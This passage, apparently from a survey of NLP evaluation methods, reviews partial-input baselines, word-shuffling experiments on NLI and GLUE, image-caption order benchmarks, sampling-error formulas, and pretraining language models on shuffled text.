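Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained models on ten inference datasets, giving them only the hypothesis. Without the premise, nobody should be able to tell whether the hypothesis follows from it. Yet on six of the ten datasets, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. On SNLI, a widely used dataset based on image captions, they reached 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer.

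Crowd workers wrote the SNLI data by reading a caption and making up one hypothesis for each label, and their habits left clues to the label in the wording. Given a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying she "is not taking money" for them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a classifier using only the hypothesis's words and pairs of neighbouring words scored 67.0% on SNLI. A model could therefore score in the high sixties on shuffled SNLI pairs without using the premise, so 33% is far too low a baseline for that test.

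Data written by language models contains similar clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test items and 88% on items written by GPT-4.

#### When the baseline fails

A dataset can have a low partial-input score and still contain such clues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction, and the other combinations followed the same pattern. No single code word favours any label, so the code words are useless to a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can use them to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

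Real data contains weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its SNLI accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. When the added word was "camera", the model correctly judged "The young boy is crying" to be a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

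A premise cut down to one noun has a retained share of 25% by the formula above. A shuffled premise still contains that noun, so a scrambled score somewhat above the floor is weak evidence that the model has worked out the premise's meaning.

#### When the baseline succeeds

A high partial-input score shows that clues exist, but a model with the full input may not rely on them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected items that simple models could solve, either from part of the input or from short runs of words. They then rewrote the context of 600 of these to change the correct answer. In one item, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was walking an ox through a green field in the original premise, and was on its back in the Sahara in the new one.

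A full-input RoBERTa model got between 75% and 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of change. On the eighth, from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% of 50 items right. So the model used the context in most cases, though the clues may still have caused some of its errors.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They kept the hypothesis, replaced the premise with one from another item, and counted how often the model dropped its original prediction of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MNLI, a broader inference dataset, did so only 47–82% of the time. Partial-input models also did very well on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, yet full-input models changed their answers there at least 97% of the time. A partial-input score alone would not have shown this difference.

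Their test assumes that a randomly chosen premise is unrelated to the hypothesis. They dropped SNLI after checking 50 swapped pairs by hand and finding that "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of them. Many SNLI captions mention a man or a woman, so two random sentences often seem to describe the same person.

#### Current models and multiple-choice questions

Chatbots need no separate training for tests that leave out part of the prompt. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran the test on 12 newer models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

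Some of this success came from shallow tricks. Given the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. In other cases the models tried to reconstruct the missing question. Their written guesses matched the original question's meaning 83% of the time when their answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues argue that reconstructing a question takes real skill, so success without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the dataset.

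For a scrambling experiment, though, the options-only score is the right floor, whatever produces it. If GPT-5 scored 60% on ARC with shuffled questions (an invented figure), the shuffled words would have added only about 4 points to its options-only score. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covered 27 models and 15 benchmarks, suggests another remedy. Large models tended to do much better when they reasoned after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answers, so removing the options takes away some of the help that raises the floor.

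### Doses, random orders and sampling error

Testing several scramble strengths shows where performance starts to fall, whereas a single strength gives one score, which may happen to lie near the intact score or the floor. O'Connor and Andreas tested two strengths between reordering sentences and shuffling every word. In distant context, reordering three-word groups removed 35% of the usable information when the groups stayed within their sentences, and 50% when they moved across the whole context.

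A comparison with no scrambling is also useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and an effect of scrambling has to be larger than that noise.

One random order may be unusually kind or harsh, so researchers often draw several for each item. Elazar and colleagues drew five replacement premises and reported the mean and standard deviation. But ten orders of one question do not amount to ten questions. If *N* is the number of questions and *k* the number of orders for each, the standard error of the average effect is

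√((*D* + *P*/*k*) / *N*),

where *D* is the variance between questions and *P* the variance between orders of the same question. Take 200 questions with invented variances of 0.04 and 0.12. One order per question gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and ten orders bring it down to 1.6. Even unlimited orders could not get it below 1.4. Treating the 2,000 results as independent would give 0.9, which is too optimistic. *evalci* (2026) reports that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones.

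Researchers should also compare the model's answers to the intact and scrambled versions of each question, because average scores don't show how many answers changed. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, the difference between two scores equals gains minus losses. Suppose scrambling 100 questions lowers a score by 10 points. If the model lost 12 correct answers and gained 2, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the probability would be about 20%.

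*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that score around 50%, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Scores on small benchmarks are imprecise. With one attempt per question and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points on 3,842 questions but 18 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. More attempts per question reduce the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but 30 problems are still a small sample of the mathematics they are meant to represent.

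The retained share combines three noisy scores, so its margin of error is even wider when the floor is close to the intact score. A researcher can estimate this margin by drawing questions at random with replacement about a thousand times, keeping all versions of each question together, and recalculating the ratio each time. If the intact score falls to the floor in some of these draws, the ratio will vary wildly, and the benchmark can't support a retained share because it is too small or too easy to answer without the text.

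## Shuffling the words of a test sentence

By 2020 language models had passed human scores on GLUE, and several research groups shuffled the words of the test sentences to see what the models were relying on. Most of the models' answers stayed the same. Later papers cite two of these studies, by Pham and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues (in *UnNatural Language Inference*), as evidence that language models ignore word order. Some of the results in these two studies support that claim much better than others.

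### Shuffled sentences on GLUE

Pham and colleagues built classifiers from three masked-word models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, for six GLUE tasks, each with two possible answers. For each classifier, they kept only the test items it had answered correctly, then dropped some to balance the two answers. Every classifier therefore started at 100% accuracy, and guessing would have given 50%. They shuffled the words of only one sentence in each item and averaged the results over ten shuffles and three models.

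| Task | What the model decides | Correct after shuffling single words | Retained share | Correct after shuffling three-word runs | Correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 51% | 1% | 56% | 72% |
| RTE | Does the text entail the sentence? | 76% | 51% | 85% | 86% |
| QQP | Are the two questions duplicates? | 83% | 66% | 89% | 87% |
| MRPC | Are the two sentences paraphrases? | 84% | 68% | 89% | 97% |
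| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 84% | 68% | 91% | 98% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89% | 79% | 95% | 94% |

The study's best-known result is that, on the five tasks other than the grammar task, between 75% and 90% of the correct answers stayed the same when single words were shuffled. A coin toss would preserve 50% of them, and correcting for this lowers the range to between 51% and 79%. The classifiers' confidence on these tasks fell by only about 2% on average.

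On the grammar task, a score of 50% is a success, because half of the items were ungrammatical to begin with and the classifiers correctly labeled nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical.

Swapping two nouns is a different kind of test because it usually leaves a grammatical sentence. In one example, a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions became one about how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions. A RoBERTa classifier was still 99% confident that a passage about Phillips managing Apollo answered it. But many swaps don't change the right answer. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely turns praise into criticism, so the 98% for sentiment means little.

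The researchers also investigated what the classifiers were using instead. For sentiment, they estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction by hiding words and measuring how the model's confidence changed. Among reviews that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions, the review was always positive when its most important word was on a list of positive words, and negative 94% of the time when that word was on a list of negative words. They estimated that one word is enough to predict the label for at least 60% of the test set.

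For the question-and-passage task, they found that 15 of the 144 attention heads link similar words in the two texts, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of position. Switching off these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97%. This is stronger evidence than the shuffling results because it identifies a mechanism that ignores word order and shows that the classifier depends on it.

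### A hundred shuffles of every pair

Sinha and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They reasoned that a model sensitive to word order might label every shuffled pair neutral, because a meaningless sentence implies nothing, or might guess. A model that treated text as a bag of words would give a shuffled pair the same label as the original. To test this, they made 100 shuffled versions of every test pair, reordering the words of both sentences, and counted how often the model "accepted" a shuffle by giving it the original pair's correct label.

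They summarised the counts in several ways. The table gives results for a large RoBERTa model trained and tested on MNLI, where it scored 90.6% on intact pairs. The guesser in the third column picks one of the three labels at random for each shuffle.

| Measure | RoBERTa | Guesser | Bag-of-words model with the same intact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one accepted shuffle (Ωmax) | 98.7% | Almost 100% | 90.6% |
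| Pairs with more than a third of shuffles accepted (Ωrand) | 79.4% | About 48% | 90.6% |
| Average share of shuffles accepted, for pairs the model got right when intact (*P*ᶜ) | 70.7% | 33% | 100% |
| The same average, for pairs it got wrong when intact but right in at least one shuffle (*P*ᶠ) | 38.3% | About 33% | No such pairs |

The paper's headline figure is 98.7%, which it presents as accuracy rising from about 90% to nearly 99% "merely by permuting the word order". Random guessing among the three labels would score higher. The chance of missing the right label 100 times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, practically zero, and 11 shuffles per pair would be enough to reach 98.8%. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the measure approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows.

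The results on Adversarial NLI (ANLI) show that the measure means little, because it can be high even when accuracy on shuffled pairs is no better than guessing. On the first of ANLI's three sets, 89.7% of pairs had at least one accepted shuffle, but combining the paper's other figures gives an average accuracy on shuffled pairs of roughly 30%.

The measure also misleads in the other direction. The researchers retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs, and Ωmax on MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on intact pairs. They describe this as a considerable improvement with room for more, since no model came close to zero. But a model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about 33%, whichever label it chose. To reach zero, a model would have to identify the right label for every shuffled pair and then choose a different one.

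*P*ᶜ supports the argument most strongly. When RoBERTa labelled an intact pair correctly, it also labelled 71% of that pair's shuffles correctly, more than twice the guesser's rate. It was also confident about the shuffles it accepted, which a model that was guessing should not be. Ωrand gives weaker support because it requires correct labels on only a third of a pair's shuffles. The "flipped" pairs, which the model labelled incorrectly when intact but correctly in at least one shuffle, add almost no support, since 38% is close to what guessing would produce.

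By the same rough calculation, RoBERTa averaged about 67% accuracy on all shuffled MNLI pairs. With guessing as the floor, it retained 59% of its accuracy above the floor. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, and it scored 54% on MNLI. Using that score as the floor lowers RoBERTa's retained share to about 36%.

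Networks that predate transformers were even less sensitive to word order. InferSent, for example, accepted 84% of the shuffles of pairs it had got right. The pattern also held in Chinese, where RoBERTa accepted 73%. The models more often accepted shuffles that kept more of the original neighbouring words together, but RoBERTa and similar models still accepted about 66% of those that kept the fewest.

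#### The human comparison

Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in natural language inference, one of them a linguist. One expert labelled 58% correctly and the other 38%. RoBERTa's score on these pairs was 100% by design, because the researchers had used only shuffles that it labelled correctly. Random guesses selected the same way would also score 100%, so the paper's conclusion that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa is based on an unfair comparison.

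It is fairer to compare the experts with RoBERTa's averages over all shuffles, although the experts may have been given easier ones. For pairs that RoBERTa got right when intact, it accepted 71% of the shuffles, while the experts labelled 65% and 41% correctly. For pairs it got wrong when intact, it accepted 38%, while the experts labelled 52% and 35% correctly. The experts' scores have margins of error of about 10 points, so the better expert's score on the first group is not clearly different from the model's. Two experts who differ this much are also weak evidence of how people in general handle shuffled text.

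### Were the models insensitive, or the tasks?

The models may have made little use of word order because the tasks never required it. The grammar task in the GLUE experiments supports this explanation. Its classifiers were built from the same three pre-trained models as the others, and they detected nearly every shuffle. Information about word order was therefore available from the pre-trained models, but the classifiers for the other tasks used it less.

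Pham and colleagues tested whether attention to word order helps on the usual tasks. Before training RoBERTa on those tasks, they trained it to recognise sentences with two words swapped. This made the classifiers 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to shuffling. If attention to word order helped, accuracy on intact sentences should have risen noticeably. Over five runs, it rose from 72.2% to 73.2% on RTE and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other four tasks.

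Shuffling also reduced accuracy more on harder tests. A RoBERTa classifier had a sensitivity score of 0.63 on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models. A score of 0 means that shuffling has no effect, and 1 means that accuracy falls to chance. The highest score on GLUE outside the grammar task was 0.49.

Predicting a missing word depends much more on word order. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa correctly filled in 30% of hidden English words in intact sentences, but under 1% after a full shuffle. Swapping grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, reduced accuracy to 8%. Even with five guesses, the model found the right word at most 7% of the time in any language after a full shuffle.

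These results don't show that the models understood the original sentences. If a model can largely solve a benchmark from unordered lists of words, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that understands sentences from one that doesn't. Telling them apart requires items on which the two would give different answers.

### Sentences whose meaning depends on order

In most sentences, such as "The chef chopped the onion", the words alone show who did what. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, focused on exceptions such as "The onion chopped the chef".

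They used *probes*, small classifiers that predict some property of a word from a model's internal representation of it. Theirs predicted whether a noun was the subject or the object of its verb. They trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2, on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. Then they sorted the test nouns by whether the word without any context suggested the right role.

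For typical nouns, the probes did well in every layer. For atypical nouns, such as inanimate subjects, they were wrong in the early layers and became accurate only in the later layers, after the model had combined each word with its context. Since typical nouns are far more common, the average over all nouns hides this change.

Context includes the other words in the sentence, so the improvement might come from those words rather than their order. To check, the researchers swapped the subject and object of real sentences and left every other word in place. In the later layers, the probes identified the new roles as well as the original ones. A bag of words could not distinguish the two versions, because they contain the same words.

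A model might also identify the subject with a crude rule, such as choosing the earlier noun. The researchers therefore trained and tested probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places, which roughly preserves whether a noun comes early or late. These probes performed close to chance on atypical nouns, so rough position was not enough to identify the subject.

The probes show that the models record who did what to whom when only word order reveals it, but a classifier built on such a model may not use that information, and one apparently did not on the Apollo question.

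Paraphrase tasks can directly test whether a model uses word order. PAWS, a dataset from 2019, contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which share every word but describe different trips. The pairs were made by swapping words and checked by people. Models trained on earlier paraphrase data did badly on such pairs, because pairs in that data that shared many words were usually paraphrases. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data helped a great deal, except in models that could not represent how distant words relate. This means the earlier training data had caused a large part of the stronger models' errors.

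### Matching captions to images

Pictures can also be used to make the right answer depend on word order. Each of the 400 examples in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in different orders. One image might show a dog biting a man and the other a man biting a dog. As *BEiTScore* (2026) explains, a model earns the text score by choosing the right caption for each image, the image score by choosing the right image for each caption, and the group score by doing both.

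Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the model's rating of how well image *i* fits caption *j*. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) defines passing the group test as rating *s*₁₁ and *s*₂₂ both higher than both *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₁. Random ratings pass one time in six, because the two highest ratings can be any of six pairs and only one pair is right. Random ratings pass the text test one time in four, and the same is true of the image test.

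*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports results for CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that rate how well a picture matches a text.

| Model | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 31.3 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.3 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 38.8 | 17.0 | 13.3 |

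A model that largely ignored word order would show roughly this pattern of doing worse than random on images and better on captions. Its ratings would depend on the picture and on which words the caption contains. Since both captions contain the same words, it would tend to rate the same picture higher for both, and so get one of them wrong. When it had to choose a caption, the two ratings would be nearly equal and tiny differences would decide, so it would score about 25%.

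*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of image-and-text tests, describes a similar failure in which models recognise the right objects but swap their roles. It also warns that 400 examples are too few for fine comparisons. The scores in the table come from models built for matching, which work differently from a chatbot that can reason about a picture.

#### Wrong captions that sound wrong

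Larger benchmarks are easier to build when each item has one picture, its true caption and some altered captions. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which followed soon after Winoground, uses this design, and models did poorly on it too. The design has a weakness that Winoground avoids.

Suppose the true caption is "a grey cat on a wooden chair" and the altered one is "chair a on cat grey a wooden". Anyone can pick the right caption without seeing the picture, because only one is grammatical. A grammatical alternative can also be easy to rule out, since "a wooden cat on a grey chair" describes a less likely scene. A language model that chooses the more probable sentence would score well on such items. In Winoground, every caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a model that prefers the same caption for both pictures is right only half the time.

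In 2023, SugarCrepe showed that on several existing benchmarks, models that never saw the picture beat models that did. It replaced scrambled captions with fluent, plausible wrong ones written by a language model, then removed items until text-only models had little to exploit. On the repaired benchmark, training methods that had seemed to teach models about word order and relations helped much less than their inventors had reported. A model trained to reject scrambled captions can apparently learn to recognise them without getting better at matching a sentence to a scene.

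### Newer models and shuffled prompts

The early experiments used models trained on each task. A chatbot instead receives the task as an instruction, and its web training data may have included the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight chatbots in late 2026. Six of them answered without writing a reasoning trace and returned a score for each possible answer.

Those scores were useful because disrupted input made the models favour one answer. When the researchers removed all the nouns, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. To correct for this, they averaged each label's score over all items and subtracted that average before picking the label with the highest score. The correction raised DeepSeek's retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%, so its raw accuracy had reflected less than half of what the model kept.

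The table gives the corrected retained shares, with guessing as the floor. In each cell, the first number is for MNLI and the second is the average over the three ANLI sets.

| Model | Single words shuffled | Two-word runs shuffled | Three-word runs shuffled | Premise removed, hypothesis intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 / 15 | 61 / 27 | 69 / 34 | 27 / 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 52 / 2 | 65 / 15 | 72 / 20 | 39 / 30 |
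| OLMo 3 7B | 52 / 2 | 64 / 12 | 70 / 19 | 32 / 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32 / 18 | 40 / 23 | 50 / 32 | 17 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 46 / 26 | – | 64 / 44 | 26 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 / 21 | – | 55 / 33 | 29 / 33 |

The same model can appear fairly robust to shuffling on MNLI but not on ANLI. With the individual words of both sentences shuffled, none of the six models did better on ANLI than with the intact hypothesis alone, and five did worse. When three-word runs were shuffled instead, Qwen and GPT-4o did better on the shuffled pairs than on the hypothesis alone. On MNLI, the models did better with the shuffled pairs than with the hypothesis alone. The larger of the two OLMo models, which had the same training data, was no more robust to shuffling than the smaller. Among the GLUE tasks, shuffling again lowered scores most on grammar judgements, while the models kept most of their score on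 sentiment.

#### Memory or clues

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might recognise its items even when shuffled. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check whether disruption affected items less when their premises appeared in that data. They made 80 comparisons across the models, benchmarks and kinds of disruption. Only seven showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions.

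Clues in the hypothesis explained more. The researchers called an MNLI item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right. When the words were shuffled, the larger OLMo model lost 10 fewer points on easy items than on hard ones, and the smaller one lost 7 fewer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no reliable difference between easy and hard items under shuffling, so the explanation is less secure for them.

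To rule out memory altogether, the researchers collected new items based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues, such as "not" in contradictions. The researchers then deleted words from the items instead of shuffling them. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models they tested kept more of their performance on the other items. Most of the new items had only one human label, and the two styles also differed in length, but length alone would not easily explain the reversal.

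The models scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without the usual clues. They could evidently draw the inference from the sentences themselves, so a high score on damaged MNLI pairs does not show that a model cannot understand intact ones.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the exception. Without nouns it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than in any other model. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, and it is not corrected for a bias toward one answer.

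#### Small disruptions in long texts

Many real prompts are long and have a few words out of place. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, moved tokens by up to five positions in Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. A Llama model scored 42.5% on intact text, 42.3% with 5% of the tokens affected, 41.4% with 10% and 37.4% with half. How much of its score the model keeps would depend on how many questions it can answer without the paper.

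Han and Ji also offer an explanation. The attention operation gives each earlier token a rating that determines how much it influences the current one. They found that this rating is close to a simple sum of two parts, one for the token's distance and one for its content (the correlation with the true rating was 0.959). Moving a word a few places changes the first part slightly and doesn't change the second, so the model can still pick out the relevant words.

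Other studies shuffle larger units, so their results don't bear on word order within a sentence. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, reordered whole sentences, passages or answer options. When GPT-4o judged whether two sentences were paraphrases, swapping them lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.72 out of 1. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the statements in a puzzle lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score but raised GPT-4o's. GPT-4o answered "yes" less often on the shuffled puzzles, and "no" was more often the correct answer.

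### Reordering that keeps the meaning

A model that uses word order properly should also ignore it when it makes no difference. Hindi and Malayalam allow many word orders for the same sentence, and the choice mostly shifts the emphasis. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) used this flexibility to vary the word order of 1,319 school mathematics problems. They had a language model mark groups of words that belong together, such as the Hindi for "with Ram", then shuffled the groups within each sentence without moving any across a conjunction.

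All six models tested lost accuracy. In Hindi, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 84% to 74%, Gemma-2-9B from 76% to 62%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 57% to 25%. The models often attached a number to the wrong person or thing. One such mistake is enough to make the answer to a mathematics problem wrong, whereas a model can make many and still judge a film review correctly.

These results count against the view that language models are insensitive to word order, if the reordered problems kept their meaning. The evidence that they did is stronger for Hindi than for Malayalam. The researchers compared each reordered problem with its original using four automatic measures of similarity. On one measure, the careful reordering scored 98.5% in Hindi, while a completely random shuffle scored 87.3%. In Malayalam the scores were 89.4% and 88.8%, so the measure barely distinguished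 the two. A language model also rated the problems for clarity and solvability, but some of the Malayalam losses may still come from questions that the reordering damaged.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared how 23 models responded to changes in the structure and wording of English sentences. Changing the structure, for instance from active to passive, lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 1.6 points. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 7.7. The researchers conclude that models rely more on particular words than on abstract knowledge of language.

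The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because some of the synonyms changed the question. In one item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original terms are names of theories, so even a student who knew the subject well might hesitate over the replacements.

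## Training a model on shuffled text

Training a model on shuffled text shows what it can learn without word order, which shuffling a test sentence does not. The two tests can give different results. A model trained on normal text might ignore word order on a task that doesn't need it, and a model trained on shuffled text might learn word order later from a few thousand normal sentences.

Researchers score models trained on shuffled text in two ways. Some fine-tune the model on normal examples of a task and compare it with a model trained on normal text throughout. Others test how well the model predicts more text scrambled in the same way. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because random shuffling makes words hard to predict but still lets the model learn which words go together. The first experiments shuffled ordinary prose, and later ones also shuffled reasoning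 traces in training data.

### Pretraining on shuffled words

*Pretraining* is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues varied only this stage for RoBERTa, using 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. They trained one model on the text as written, one with the words of each sentence shuffled, and three with the order of runs of two, three or four words shuffled. Another was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency. They also trained a model on normal text but without position vectors, so it had no information about word order. For comparison, they included a model with no pretraining. They then fine-tuned every model on normal examples of each task.

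The table gives accuracy on six of the tasks. The retained share is for the shuffled-word model, with the frequency-sampled model as the floor.

| Task | Normal text | Words shuffled | Words drawn by frequency | No position vectors | No pretraining | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 | 87% |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 | 87% |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 84% |
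| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 76% |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 74% |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 68% |

The shuffled-word model scored an average of 3.3 points below the normal one, including on QQP, where the gap was under 0.3 points. When the shuffling kept runs of four words intact, the average gap shrank to 1.3 points. The PAWS result is the most surprising, since PAWS pairs differ mainly in word order. The model without position vectors did little better on PAWS than an untrained one.

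The choice of floor matters less here than in many test-time experiments. On MNLI, the model with no pretraining scored 65.7, so the shuffled-word model kept 83% of the gain from pretraining ((82.6 − 65.7)/(86.1 − 65.7)). The frequency-sampled model is a stricter floor because it had also learned which words exist and how common they are. The retained share is 76% with that floor. Most of pretraining's benefit on this task evidently came from learning which words appear in the same sentence.

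The shuffled-word model did so well on PAWS that it must have learned about word order somewhere, probably during fine-tuning. To check, the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, then tested on normal sentences. Accuracy fell only slightly on QQP and QNLI but noticeably on the other tasks, with the largest drops on the grammar task, RTE and PAWS.

The shuffled-word model did much worse on tests without fine-tuning. In one, the model had to give a higher probability to the right form of a verb, singular or plural, when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled-word model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. So pretraining on shuffled words taught the model little about agreement, which could not be seen from its high scores after fine-tuning.

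Probes for grammatical structure are harder to interpret. Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained a probe to identify which words in a sentence depend on which. It was right 80% of the time with the normal model, 69% with the shuffled-word model and 74% with the frequency-sampled model. The frequency-sampled model could hardly have learned syntax from words drawn at random, so the probe probably learned much of the task from its own training.

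Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, tested the same shuffled-word model with a simpler probe, which can only apply a linear map and then link words that end up close together. The probe found at most 9.3% of the syntactic links in this model, compared with 81.5% in BERT. Its result is better evidence about the model because a simpler probe is less able to learn syntax on its own.

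A test of world knowledge has a similar problem. In *Word Order and World Knowledge*, Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024) tested these models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA", and shuffling the training text made only a slight difference. But the frequency-sampled model also did about as well as the normal one. Its training text contained almost no information about which city belongs to which country, apart from any names that stayed whole, so the test probably measured something other than facts learned from the text.

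### How word order leaked in

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text kept some of its original order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a word such as "bookshelf" stayed together in the right order. A model can learn from such words that neighbouring positions belong together, which helps when it later processes normal sentences.

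To isolate this effect, Abdou and colleagues trained much smaller RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences and compared the vectors the models learned for each position. Shuffling whole words produced a regular pattern of similarity between nearby positions, like the one in the full-size models. Shuffling tokens weakened the pattern but left some structure.

They traced the remaining structure to sentence length. Short sentences contain different words from long ones ("thank", for example, is common in short sentences such as "thank you"), and only long sentences have a fortieth word. A model can therefore learn something about position even from words in random order. The researchers tested this with text made by drawing words at random. A pattern appeared in the position vectors when short and long sentences had separate word frequencies, but not when all sentences shared the same ones. Short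 sentences also keep some of their word order after shuffling, since many neighbouring pairs stay together by chance.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first, using the words' internal representations. With 10,000 examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled-word model and 50% for the model without position vectors. The sentences in this test were in normal order, and any model that adds a position vector to each token may carry that position through to its output, even if its training text preserved no natural word order.

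### Tasks that fine-tuning could not rescue

Abdou and colleagues also fine-tuned the original models on harder tasks. The retained shares below again use the frequency-sampled model as the floor. MultiRC, ReCoRD and CB are scored by F1, which balances missed answers against wrong ones, and the other tasks are scored by accuracy.

| Task | What the model does | Normal text | Words shuffled | Words drawn by frequency | Retained share |
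|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Answers questions about a paragraph | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 | 89% |
| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name from a news article | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 71% |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 65% |
| CB | Judges whether a text commits its author to a claim | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 62% |
| WiC | Decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 56% |
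| BoolQ | Answers yes-or-no questions | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 52% |
| WinoGrande | Works out whom or what a gap or pronoun refers to | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 36% |
| WSC | Works out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 | Below 0 |

Abdou and colleagues group COPA with MultiRC as tasks on which shuffling did little harm, because the normal model led by less than two points on each. But normal pretraining added only 5.5 points on COPA, and shuffling removed about a third of that gain. On ReCoRD, where the gap in points between the normal and shuffled-word models was largest, shuffling removed 29% of the gain from pretraining.

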